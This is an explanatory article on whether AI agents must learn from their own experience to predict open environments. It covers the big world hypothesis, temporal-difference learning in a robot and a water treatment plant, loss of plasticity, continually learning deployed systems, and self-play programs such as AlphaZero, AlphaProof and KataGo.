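# Learning from experience and the limits of simulation: how agents come to predict an open world

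## Why prediction might have to be learned from experience

In artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is any system, such as a robot or a trading program, that takes in information about its surroundings and responds with actions. To act sensibly, it has to predict what will happen next and what its actions will cause. An agent's surroundings, called its environment, are open if nobody can list the possible events in advance and the regularities can change. Some researchers hold that an agent will predict well in an open environment only if it learns from what happens to it there. They think simulations and models built from old records leave out too much of the world.

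The vocabulary of the debate comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error. In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) describe the exchange between agent and environment as three series of signals. The agent sends actions and receives observations, which need not reveal the full state of the environment, and a reward, a single number that defines its goal. These series make up the agent's experience, which in their account is the only information it has. Because many predictors only watch, it is more useful to define experience as the stream of observations and outcomes that an agent receives while it acts in, or watches, the environment it must predict. An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions.

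A bicycle courier can learn from experience to predict how long the ride from the station to the hospital will take. After each ride, she shifts her estimate towards the time it took. Her employer might prefer a simulator, a program that produces imagined outcomes in place of real ones. A programmer would enter the street map, the timing of the lights and a typical cycling speed, then run the trip a thousand times. Or the employer might use a data-derived model, a predictor fitted to records of the past and then applied to new cases. For example, a formula fitted to last year's delivery records could predict the time of today's ride from the distance, hour and weather.

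Then the city closes a bridge, and on the first morning all the estimates are wrong. By the third day the courier's estimate is about right. The simulator's stays wrong until somebody edits the map, and the formula's stays wrong until somebody refits it to records that include the closure. For the formula, the closure is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was built on and those in which it is used. The formula is also a frozen model, meaning that its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) don't change while it is in use. The courier does something closer to online updating, which changes the parameters as each new observation arrives.

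The map and the records are more useful when a parcel is going to a suburb she has never visited, because they cover it well and she has learned little about it from her own rides. She would also rather use the records to find out which junctions are dangerous than learn it by having a collision.

### The claim

The current form of this claim dates from 2025, when David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI had learned most of what it could from human writing. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, and Silver helped build AlphaGo and AlphaZero, programs that mastered the board game Go. They reason that existing human data don't contain new theorems and inventions, so a strong agent needs data that improve as it does, and "any static procedure for synthetically generating data will quickly become outstripped". In their view, only the agent's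 own interaction with an environment supplies such data.

Silver and Sutton also argue from history. An agent trained on human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved past each view by making hypotheses and running experiments, and an agent without the same contact with the world would keep repeating the assumptions in its training data. They grant that agents have reached or passed human level in simulators, in backgammon, Go and several video games. But those were closed problems with a precisely defined reward, they say, and the agents never progressed to open-ended ones. Robotics researchers call part of this difficulty the reality gap, the difference between how a policy performs in a simulator and in the real world.

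Sutton was blunter in an August 2026 podcast interview, which he gave alongside his former student Khurram Javed. The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's transcript, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls the AI industry's turn to synthetic data (training examples generated by a program) "just a big mistake". He says the program will be small, so the world it describes will be small too. It will leave out the friction and wear in a robot's motors and what is going on in other people's minds.

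Javed makes a different objection, that somebody has to decide which synthetic data are good, so the method is limited by human expertise. He imagines a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Experts would have to work out how to fly that way before they could generate the right examples, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights would not need to wait for them. When the interviewer objected that self-driving car companies train largely in simulation and do well, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken. The engineers build the simulator, find that it differs too much from the real road, and fix it, so people are still using the real world to correct the model.

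He then made a concession: "The agents should learn from simulators, but simulators they make themselves." An agent that has learned its own simulator can correct it whenever a prediction fails. AI researchers call such a simulator, which predicts what follows from a given action, a learned model or world model. The idea was already in the earlier documents. In the Alberta Plan, agents plan with a learned model. Silver and Sutton describe a health assistant whose world model predicts how a user's sleep will change after a piece of advice. The assistant revises the model as it learns how the user actually slept.

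Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a system needs more than observation. A system that has learned from video the order in which traffic lights change will predict green, yellow and red correctly. When the light breaks down, it has no other knowledge to rely on, because it has never learned what an action would do. If they are right, an agent learns something by acting that it could not learn from any amount of passive observation, at least when it has to predict the effects of its own interventions.

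### The big world hypothesis

These positions rest on an argument that Javed and Sutton set out in a 2024 paper, *The Big World Hypothesis and Its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence*. The argument starts from the premise that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. Javed observes in the interview that the two largest AI systems could not model each other because they would be equally complex. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent cannot even hold a complete model of itself, since that model would have to be as big as the agent.

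Every model an agent holds is therefore an approximation, and usually a crude one. The courier's travel time depends on the errands of several thousand drivers, but she keeps only a few numbers in her head. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes learned simulators, too, as only ever approximately correct, and liable to go badly wrong on questions far from their training data.

An agent with limited capacity can only approximate the world, and an approximation that is tolerable on average may be poor where the agent happens to be. The agent does better to fit its model to its present surroundings and refit it when they change. To the agent, the world then seems non-stationary, which means that its regularities change over time, or appear to change to an observer who cannot see their causes.

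A small example makes the last step exact. An agent moves between two regions. A signal reads 1 in one region and 0 in the other, each stay lasts 100 steps, and the agent can store a single number, its prediction of the next reading. If the number has to stay fixed, the best choice is 0.5. It is wrong by 0.5 at every step, for a squared error of 0.25. A tracker instead moves its number halfway towards each reading:

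new prediction = old prediction + ½ × (reading − old prediction)

When the agent crosses into a new region, the tracker's prediction is almost completely wrong, and the squared error is 1. After that the error halves at each step, so the squared errors run 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, and add up to 4/3. Spread over the 100 steps of the stay, that averages about 0.013, roughly a nineteenth of what the best fixed number achieves. (The same correction by a fraction of the error drives temporal-difference learning, a method for predicting outcomes further ahead.)

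The idea comes from *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007). The paper points out that the regions and rules of such a world never change. An agent that could count to 100 would predict every reading once it had learned the timing, so tracking helps only because the agent is too limited to represent its world fully.

*Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008) reports a less tidy version. The agent wandered at random among twenty places, ten black and ten white, and looked at the colour only on some steps. It had to give the probability of black, and a logarithmic penalty punished confident mistakes most heavily. The best fixed prediction had a penalty of 0.69. The best trackers had penalties of 0.10 when the agent looked on 80 per cent of steps, 0.24 when it looked on half of them and 0.45 when it looked on a fifth. Trackers that made very large corrections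 did worse than the fixed prediction, because their predictions came so close to certainty about one colour that it took many observations to correct them.

Tracking helps only because the near future resembles the present, a property that Koop calls temporal coherence. If the signal were a new fair coin toss at each step, the halfway tracker would average a squared error of 1/3, which is worse than the 0.25 of the agent that always guesses 0.5. The big world argument therefore has to assume that the world is temporally coherent as well as big.

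Koop's other experiment makes the contrast between experience and simulation less clear, because it showed tracking inside a simulator. Two programs played Go on a 5×5 board. One had learned a single set of values to use in all positions. The other started each game with no learned values and learned during play, from simulated games that began at the current position. The second program won most of the games and spent less time learning overall. Its simulator was exact because the rules of Go are known.

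### What the formal versions prove

Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) formalize the argument using information theory in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*. Their agent keeps a summary of its history, called its state, and its capacity is the maximum amount of information about that history the state can hold. They measure the agent's error as the average distance between the prediction the full history would support and the prediction the state supports. A world is non-stationary for an agent if each new observation continues to provide information about later observations that the agent's state lacks. This can be true even when an observer who remembered everything would have nothing left to learn. An agent that stops learning in such a world loses that information and predicts less accurately as a result.

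Kumar and colleagues also note an exception. If every part of the history is equally informative about the future, an agent with a full memory gains nothing by replacing an old fact with a new one, and a fixed answer can still be the best it can do. They set such worlds aside as unrealistic, but this is a judgement about the real world and doesn't follow from their mathematics.

That paper assumes that the agent is limited. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) derive the limit from the agent's position inside the world. Their environment is a computation that can run any program, and each small part of it changes according to its immediate neighbours. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells governed by one simple rule. An agent is a pattern that occupies finitely many cells. They prove that its capacity cannot exceed the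 size of its internal state, and therefore that some sequences of inputs and outputs are beyond it. Making the agent bigger does not remove the limit, because the grid around it is endless.

Their second result, that an agent which stops learning is suboptimal, applies only to agents that pursue a goal they designed, called interactivity. This is roughly the amount of complexity in an agent's future behaviour that can be predicted from its past. They estimate it by taking the prediction errors of a frozen copy of the agent's predictor and subtracting those of a copy that keeps learning. An agent that stops learning scores zero because the two copies are then identical. The theorem therefore shows that agents rewarded for learning should keep learning, but it doesn't establish whether a frozen model is worse at forecasting travel times. Sustaining interactivity was also difficult in practice.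 In experiments by Lewandowski and colleagues, standard deep neural networks failed to do so, and only simpler, linear networks succeeded.

### Objections

Experience is also past data. The courier learns from a ride only after it is over, so her estimate is still a model derived from data, though the data set is small and recent. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that past observations prove nothing about the next one unless the future resembles the past, and that only past observations support the belief that it does. Learning from experience does not solve this problem. On the morning the bridge closed, the courier was as late as she would have been if she had used the formula.

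A learner can claim that its mistakes will not last as long. Bowling and Elelimy (2025) take roughly this position in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*. For an agent that never stops learning, they write, all past experience is training and all future experience is testing. They propose to judge the agent in hindsight, by whether some systematic change to its policy, such as following one fixed policy throughout, would have done better in the situations it actually met. An agent can pass this test without any assumption that the world is regular. But the guarantee is modest. In the world of two regions, an agent that always guessed 0.5 would pass if it were compared only with other fixed guesses.

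A second objection is that large models may have capacity to spare. A large language model, a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to predict how it continues, can have hundreds of billions of parameters, and the ride to the hospital hardly requires that many. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) considers a decision-maker with limited memory as both its memory and the complexity of its problem grow. If memory grows faster than complexity, the loss under the best learning rule shrinks to zero. If memory grows no faster, the loss does not vanish, and under a further assumption about how probability is spread over the possible states, it eventually gets worse even as memory grows. So the same model may be large for one task and small for another, and we can't tell which just from knowing that the world is bigger than the model.

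Spare capacity, though, does not help with facts that were not in the data, such as a bridge closure after training ended. A frozen model can account for the closure only if somebody includes the news in its input. This approach can work. The rule "predict whatever the last reading was" has no parameters to update, yet in the world of two regions it errs once per stay and has an average error of 0.01, slightly better than the tracker. Language models adapt to the text in their input in a similar way. A footnote in Silver and Sutton's essay counts adaptation to feedback within a model's input as a form of learning from experience. In the 2026 interview, Sutton was less accepting of this view and repeatedly pointed out that the weights (the parameters) never change. Javed agreed that new input alters a model's state but held that the weights must be able to change as well, in case something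 that was true for twenty years stops being true.

Sutton's criticism of synthetic data conflicts with current practice. The Next Web article *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix ... is 'a big mistake'* reports that Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on roughly 400 billion synthetic tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and that Nvidia has released about 10 trillion for its Nemotron models. The article also describes a dispute among researchers. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own output deteriorate, an effect now known as model collapse. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that this happens when synthetic data replace human data, but not when the two accumulate together.

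Both can be right, as an example shows. Suppose a model generates 1,000 examples, and some event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each. There is about a 37 per cent chance that it appears in none of them. If so, a successor trained only on those examples may treat the event as impossible, and the next successor will have no way to recover it. If developers keep the original human records in the training data, the event stays there too. They can therefore avoid collapse, but that does not answer Sutton's complaint that synthetic worlds are too small to begin with.

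Mathematics and programming are harder cases for Javed, because a machine can check the answers. Silver and Sutton's favourite example is AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more with a formal proving system, which accepts a proof only if every step follows. No expert had to sort the good data from the bad, so Javed's bottleneck did not arise. Silver and Sutton call those proofs experience, though they could as fairly be called synthetic data. Either way, the checker's verdicts are real outcomes, because any proof it accepts is valid. The ride to the hospital has no such checker, so someone has to make the trip to test a predicted time. Even without a checker, a simulator can sometimes be better for training than the real thing. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), agents that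 had practised in a learned simulator outscored agents that had practised on a live search engine.

### A strong and a weak reading

Silver, Sutton and Javed have made statements that support two different claims. The stronger claim is that only experience gives reliable predictions in an open environment, and that simulators and models derived from data will fail there however well people build them. Sutton seems to make this claim when he dismisses synthetic data and calls any simulation of the world "microscopic". The weaker claim is that a model can come from any source, as long as real outcomes keep correcting it.

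Most of what they have written fits the weak reading better. Silver and Sutton note that experience and human data are not exact opposites. In the interview, Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning should work together, and Javed did not object to any amount of training before a model's release, as long as learning continues afterward. The argument so far also favors the weak reading. Hume's problem applies to experience as much as to records, and in the courier's unfamiliar suburb, records are plainly the better guide.

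The problem with the weak reading is that hardly anyone would deny it. Engineers already act on it when they repair a driving simulator after problems on the road. Sutton and Javed add the opinion that the agent itself should do the correcting, all the time, instead of people doing it at intervals. That opinion could easily be wrong in a particular case. For example, a delivery company that refits its formula every night to the trips of a hundred riders may well predict better than one rider who adjusts after each trip.

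The readings also differ in what would count against them. A simulator or frozen model that repeatedly predicted well in an open environment would be evidence against the strong reading. Evidence against the weak reading would require a model that stayed accurate while the world changed, without any engineer or machine comparing its predictions with what happened.

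## A robot and a water treatment plant that predict their own sensor readings

A machine with sensors can check its own predictions without anyone labeling data or building a simulator. If it predicts how bright the light will be in a few seconds, it can soon compare that prediction with the reading from its light sensor. Modayil, White and Sutton (2011), in *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*, taught a small robot thousands of predictions this way while it drove around a pen. Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023) later applied the same method to a drinking-water plant in *GVFs in the Real World*, and compared a model that kept learning with a frozen copy. The plant is a more open environment than the pen because it depends on a river.

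### From a stream of readings to a prediction

Both studies used temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Sutton introduced in 1988. The method corrects each prediction using the next one. Suppose the courier leaves the station expecting a 20-minute ride to the hospital. After 8 minutes she reaches the market, and the rest of the ride usually takes another 15. She now expects the whole ride to take 23 minutes, so she can raise her estimate for rides from the station before she arrives.

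A stream of sensor readings has no point of arrival, so the researchers had to decide what to predict. They chose a discounted sum of all future readings:

next reading + γ × the reading after it + γ² × the one after that + …

The discount rate γ (gamma) is at least 0 and less than 1, so later readings count for less. If every reading were 1, the sum would be 1/(1 − γ), and researchers treat this number as the prediction's time horizon in steps. A γ of 0.8 gives a horizon of five steps. The weights shrink gradually, so the next five readings carry about two-thirds of the total weight and later readings carry the rest.

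The sum at any moment equals the next reading plus γ times the sum that starts one step later. The learner doesn't know that later sum, but it has a prediction of it, which can stand in:

target = next reading + γ × next prediction

new prediction = old prediction + α × (target − old prediction)

The difference in brackets is the TD error, and the step size α (alpha) sets how much of it the learner corrects. Suppose the old prediction is 2.0, the next reading is 1, the next prediction is 3 and γ = 0.8. The target is then 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4, so the TD error is 3.4 − 2.0 = 1.4. With a step size of 0.1, the prediction rises by 0.14, to 2.14. The tracker in the world of two regions made the same kind of correction, but its target was the reading alone.

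Without the stand-in, a learner that takes ten readings a second and has a horizon of 8 seconds would have to wait about 37 seconds for the readings that carry 99 per cent of the weight. Janjua and colleagues point out that forecasters who predict the reading exactly 100 steps ahead must similarly store each case for 100 steps before they can learn from it. TD learning makes its first correction after one step, and it needs the same amount of memory and computing however long the horizon is.

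The drawback is that the next prediction may be wrong, especially early on. A robot that passes a lamp once a lap might keep a separate prediction for each tenth of a second. On the first lap, only the prediction just before the lamp improves. On the second lap, the one before that improves too, because the prediction that follows it has changed. The improvement moves back one step per lap, so it takes 80 laps to reach the point 8 seconds before the lamp.

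Eligibility traces speed this up. A trace is a fading record of what the learner recently based its predictions on. The learner uses each new TD error to correct everything in the record, with larger corrections for more recent entries. At each step, the learner multiplies the record by γ × λ, where λ (lambda) is a setting between 0 and 1. In the worked example, with λ = 0.9, this factor is 0.72, so the error of 1.4 would also raise the prediction made one step earlier by 0.10 and the one before that by 0.07. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a scale from the one-step method, at 0, to learning from the full outcome, at 1.

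In most of reinforcement learning, a value function predicts the discounted sum of future rewards. The same calculation works equally well for other signals, such as a light reading, a temperature or a pressure. A value function for any such signal is a general value function, or GVF.

### The robot

Psychologists call it "nexting" when people and animals constantly predict what they are about to sense, such as the next note of a tune. Modayil and colleagues wanted a robot to do the same. Their robot followed the walls of a square wooden pen, about two metres on a side, with a lamp at one edge, and completed a lap roughly every 40 seconds. Its 53 sensor readings included light, the distance to nearby obstacles, acceleration, the magnetic field, and the current and temperature of its own motors.

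A program turned these readings into 6,065 features, each either 1 or 0. It divided the range of each sensor into overlapping intervals, did the same for pairs of neighbouring sensors, and set a feature to 1 when the current reading fell inside its interval. At any moment, 457 features were 1, and each prediction was the sum of their weights. TD learning adjusted the weights.

The robot made 2,160 predictions at once, at horizons of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds. Of these, 212 were for the 53 sensors, one per sensor at each horizon, and the other 1,948 were for a random selection of the features. The predictions used about 13 million weights. An ordinary laptop updated the weights every 100 milliseconds, and each update took only 55 milliseconds.

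The robot did most of its learning in the first 30 minutes, or about 45 laps. The same features and settings worked for all the predictions. After two and a half hours, the 8-second prediction for one light sensor rose before the robot reached the lamp and began to fall before the sensor's reading did.

To judge the accuracy of the predictions, Modayil and colleagues logged three hours and 20 minutes of data and calculated which fixed weights would have fitted the log best. By the end, the online learner's error on the light sensor was almost as low. This was a good result for a learner that saw each reading once, because the offline calculation used the whole log. Both sets of weights came from the same laps of the same pen, so the comparison didn't test experience against another source of knowledge. The offline calculation also needed more computation than the online method. Its computation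 grows with the cube of the number of features and was barely feasible with 6,065 of them, and it produces nothing until the log is complete.

The robot learned its weights from experience, but engineers had designed the 6,065 features that made good predictions possible. A learner with only one feature, which was always 1, predicted badly however long it ran.

The learning curve for the light sensor has a jog in the middle. The robot had to stop about every 14 minutes to let its motors cool, and once it stopped beside the lamp. The online learners began to make poor predictions, presumably because the light had faded within seconds on earlier laps and now it stayed on. The error came down again afterwards. A frozen copy of the weights would also have predicted poorly during the stop, but it would have predicted well again as soon as the robot drove off. The online learners had to undo some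 of what they had learned during the stop.

Little else could happen in the pen, so the study is weak evidence about open environments. The robot also followed a fixed rule, except for a random action on one step in twenty. The predictions therefore describe what follows when the robot behaves as usual, and it could not use them to work out what would happen if it turned around.

### The plant

A drinking-water plant adds chemicals to river water to make the dirt clump together, then draws the water through a filter membrane. Several times a day, it pumps water backwards through the membrane to clean it. The plant that Janjua and colleagues studied has 480 sensors that report once a second, producing more than 31 million sets of readings a year.

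Some changes in these readings follow a timetable, such as those caused by a maintenance test at 4:30 every morning, but many do not. In winter, the water flowing under the river ice is cold and clear. The spring thaw raises the flow and brings mud and organic matter, and heavy rain in early summer causes further surges. Sensors get dirty over several weeks and give noisy readings until an operator cleans them. Operators also shut the plant down for unscheduled repairs, and a fire in the town can suddenly increase demand. Predicting all this would require information about the weather, the condition of the riverbed and what farmers upstream were putting on their fields. The plant is therefore non-stationary for a model that receives only the sensor readings, as the big world hypothesis would predict.

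For the main comparison, Janjua and colleagues trained a neural network on readings from 1 to 23 November and used the rest of the month to choose its settings. They then ran two copies on the first week of December. One stayed frozen, and the other made a TD update at every ten-second step. Both predicted the temperature of the incoming water and the pressure on the membrane, with a horizon of roughly 17 minutes. Both were far from the correct values at the start of the week. The updating copy soon came close to them and stayed close for the rest of the week, while the frozen copy could not adjust. The evidence is plots for two sensors over seven days, so it establishes the direction of the effect better than its size.

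The December "deployment" was a replay of logged readings, which the researchers fed to the two copies in their original order without letting either look ahead. This matters little for accuracy, because the predictions had no influence on the plant and a live system would have made the same ones. But a replay leaves out the practical problems of a live system, such as lost connections.

The frozen model also did well over short periods. In an earlier experiment, a network trained on four days of readings accurately predicted the next 24 hours without any updates. Rivers and filters change little in a day, so there was hardly any distribution shift to correct.

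Even the updating copy benefited from old records. Networks that first trained on the logs did much better than networks that started from scratch, and Janjua and colleagues concluded that it makes most sense to use such data when they are available. The logs also let them choose the step size in advance, by treating the last part of the record as if it were deployment. Both results are evidence against the strong reading of the claim.

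The comparison also left out the most obvious competitor, a network that engineers refit every night. By the first of December, the frozen copy had not been trained on new data for a week. Janjua and colleagues defend this delay as realistic because logs go missing and plants close for repairs, and they argue that water conditions can change within a day. A nightly refit might still have removed most of the performance gap, as it might for the delivery company with a hundred riders.

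Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, returned to this plant, in Drayton Valley, Alberta, with more than two years of logs. They trained a TD predictor of membrane pressure on six months of data, then replayed periods that began one week, one month and three months after the training data ended. In the earliest period, very small step sizes worked well, so the predictor hardly needed to change. The smallest step sizes did worse in each later period. This result is more informative than the December week about when updating helps, because it shows that the need for updating grew with the age of the training data.

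Coblin and colleagues also tried to build simulators of the plant from its logs. Neural networks that predicted one step at a time, and took their own output as the next input, tended to collapse after about 50 to 100 steps. A cruder simulator, which looked up the recorded moments most similar to the current one and continued with what had followed them, produced realistic pressure curves for 30,000 steps. It failed to reproduce the changes of a particular month, so it could not replace experience, but it could help to choose a step size for a learner that was starting from scratch.

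### What it costs to keep updating

The tracker in the world of two regions lost its knowledge of one region within a few steps of entering the other. Neural networks can forget in the same way on a larger scale, because they use the same weights in many situations and a correction for one can spoil the predictions for another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A plant model that adapts to clear water all winter might lose most of what it learned from the last spring thaw before the next one comes. A common precaution is a replay buffer, which stores earlier observations so that the learner can keep relearning from them. Janjua and colleagues found that a buffer made hardly any difference, but their tests were too short for an old season to return.

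Faulty sensors cause a different problem, because the learner adapts to their false readings. Suppose a sensor that always reads 1 breaks and reads 0. With γ = 0.8, the correct prediction had been 5. If the step size is 0.1 and nothing else changes, each update now multiplies the prediction by 0.98, and after 100 updates it is down to about 0.7. When an operator repairs the sensor, the learner has to relearn the prediction, while a frozen model would still have its old weights. The learner should adapt if the world has changed but keep its old prediction if the sensor has failed, and it cannot tell from the sensor alone which has happened.

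The problem that has drawn the most research recently is loss of plasticity, a decline in the ability to learn anything new, as distinct from forgetting old knowledge. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained a network to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, then gave it a new pair, and continued for thousands of pairs. The tasks did not get harder. On early ones the network correctly classified up to 88 per cent of pictures it had not seen before, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

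The other main test used a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk while the friction of the floor changed every two million steps. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. It broke down even when the friction stayed the same. After 20 million steps the ant failed in every attempt. Many units in the networks had become dormant, meaning they hardly ever responded to any input.

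Dohare and colleagues also found a remedy, an algorithm called continual backpropagation that occasionally picks one of the least useful units and gives it new random input weights. The new unit's output weights start at zero, so it doesn't disturb existing predictions. In one experiment the algorithm replaced a unit in the last layer about once every 200 updates, which was enough to prevent the decline. A penalty on large weights also helped. The problem therefore affects the usual training methods and isn't inherent to neural networks.

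Neither prediction study was likely to run into it. The robot's predictor was linear, so it had no hidden units that could go dormant, and the plant's network made only about 60,000 updates in its December week. A network that updated every second would make more than 31 million updates in a year.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) found that larger networks also became worse at learning, but later. They trained language models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each. After every round, they measured how efficiently a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, which was not among the eight. The smallest models got worse immediately after the first round, while a model with 83 million parameters began to decline only after the seventh, or 280 billion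 tokens. The largest model first became more than 1.5 per cent better at learning Vietnamese, then began to get worse too. Doubling a model's size less than doubled the delay. The models were very small by current standards, so applying the same curve to today's largest models is an extrapolation.

Researchers do not agree on the cause. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) note that most proposed explanations have counter-examples. For PPO, they trace much of the trouble to declining exploration. As the agent varies its actions less, the corrections to its network become larger and less stable. They support this with proofs, benchmark tests and a trial on a robot arm.

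Learning from one observation at a time, called streaming learning, is also difficult. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) recounts how the field moved away from it, partly because stored data can be reused and partly because neural networks became unstable without stored data. Streaming methods have since become more competitive. In *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy and White (2026) report streaming algorithms with eligibility traces that match or beat PPO, which stores its data, in most of the environments they tried.

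### Systems that learn while in use

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) think these drawbacks are worth accepting. *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, their position paper, criticizes the usual practice of training an agent, freezing it for release and retraining it when its performance has dropped too far. They restrict their argument to environments that are too complex for the agent to master and that still provide a trustworthy reward signal after release. In such cases no fixed policy the agent can reach is the best, so the best agent never stops learning. A program that plays perfect checkers has no need to keep learning, but they think most agents do, because outside events and the agent's own actions change the world, people revise the agent's goals, and things happen that never occurred in training.

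Their most recent example is Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers train it on whether users accept the suggestions, and release a new version every hour and a half to two hours. As a result, Cursor Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. This suggests that frequent correction by real outcomes helps, but because each version stays frozen until the next release, it doesn't show whether the correction has to come with every observation.

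Since 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft has used a system that updates its estimates from the results of matching drivers with passengers. Each match moves a driver across the city, which changes the choices available later. Lyft tested the system by alternating between policies in the live market, which gives much better evidence than comparing one year with the next. The company credits the system with more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. Its engineers attribute the gain to the system's ability to adapt, but the test does not separate the effect of that ability from the effect of the rest of the new algorithm.

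Behdin and colleagues consider the objection that retraining is already a form of adaptation. They agree that it is, but say the important difference is whether the system or its engineers decide when to update. They also concede that a degraded sensor can corrupt the learning signal, and that their argument does not hold where nobody can trust the feedback. The water plant, with its dirty sensors, is close to this case.

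Most engineers still keep learning separate from operation. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on methods that gather data and learn from them before the controller starts operating. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes a compromise in which a system learns online during each deployment, and its developers analyse the data it collected offline before the next one.

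The work at Drayton Valley has since moved from prediction to control. During the research phase, the pilot plant sent its treated water into the sewage system so that experiments could not affect the town's supply, according to *ISL Adapt*, a page from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). Martha White and Adam White, who worked on both water studies, later founded the company RLCore. *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that RLCore's software now adjusts the plant's chemical doses and how often it washes its filters, within ranges that the operators set. Amii's *From Research to Reality* describes the system as learning in real time and reports that three plants use it.

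Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* reports that the town's pilot cut chemical use by 13 per cent and the water wasted during filter cleaning by 15 per cent. In a June 2026 press release, RLCore claimed savings of 15 to 25 per cent in chemicals and energy across its live deployments, and advertised that its product needs no simulator of the plant. These figures come from the seller and its partners, and savings depend on much besides accurate prediction. None of the figures comes from comparing the system with a frozen copy of itself, so the replayed week in December is still the better evidence that the updating helps.

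## Agents that practise in games and in learned simulators

The robot and the water plant could learn only as fast as their sensors produced data. A chess program can learn much faster, because the rules determine exactly what follows from each move and a computer can apply them without error. The games it plays against itself are simulated, but they are also real games of chess. When an agent has to learn its simulator from data, the simulator may be wrong, so what happens in simulation can differ from what the agent would actually experience.

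### Exact simulators

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave AlphaZero the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) but no human games. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, Monte Carlo tree search tries many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has seldom tried. After each game, training shifts the network's estimate towards the actual result and its move probabilities towards the moves the search preferred. The improved network then guides the search in later games.

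AlphaZero began with random moves, and after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips it was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million. Silver and Sutton write that it found strategies for chess and Go that changed how people play.

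A formal proof checker is an exact simulator too. AlphaProof generated its hundred million proofs by practising with one called Lean. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe how the agent receives a list of what remains to be proved at each step and chooses a tactic, a small program that advances the proof. Each tactic lowers the agent's score by one point, which encourages it to look for short proofs.

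People supplied AlphaProof with more than the 100,000 proofs it started from. Its network first trained on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and a language model turned about a million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million formal statements. The translations didn't have to be faithful, because AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement as written, and Lean could reliably check the result even if the statement didn't match the original problem. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition, though it needed days of computation. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a program for geometry problems, it scored the same as a silver medallist.

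### Opponents that self-play had not produced

The rules of Go are exact, but a player's environment also includes the opponent. In self-play the opponent is always a copy of the program, so the program may never meet a player with a very different style.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. This adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and its training took about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's own. It lost to human amateurs, but it won 97 per cent of games when KataGo played at a setting far above the level of the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

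The adversary wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which it then surrounds and captures. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often doesn't collapse until one move before the capture. KataGo had played far more Go than any person and had the rules exactly right, yet its prediction in these games was confident and badly wrong. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it to win more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage.

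KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08 per cent at first, from positions with such rings. This almost completely stopped the original adversary. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of its games against the repaired program.

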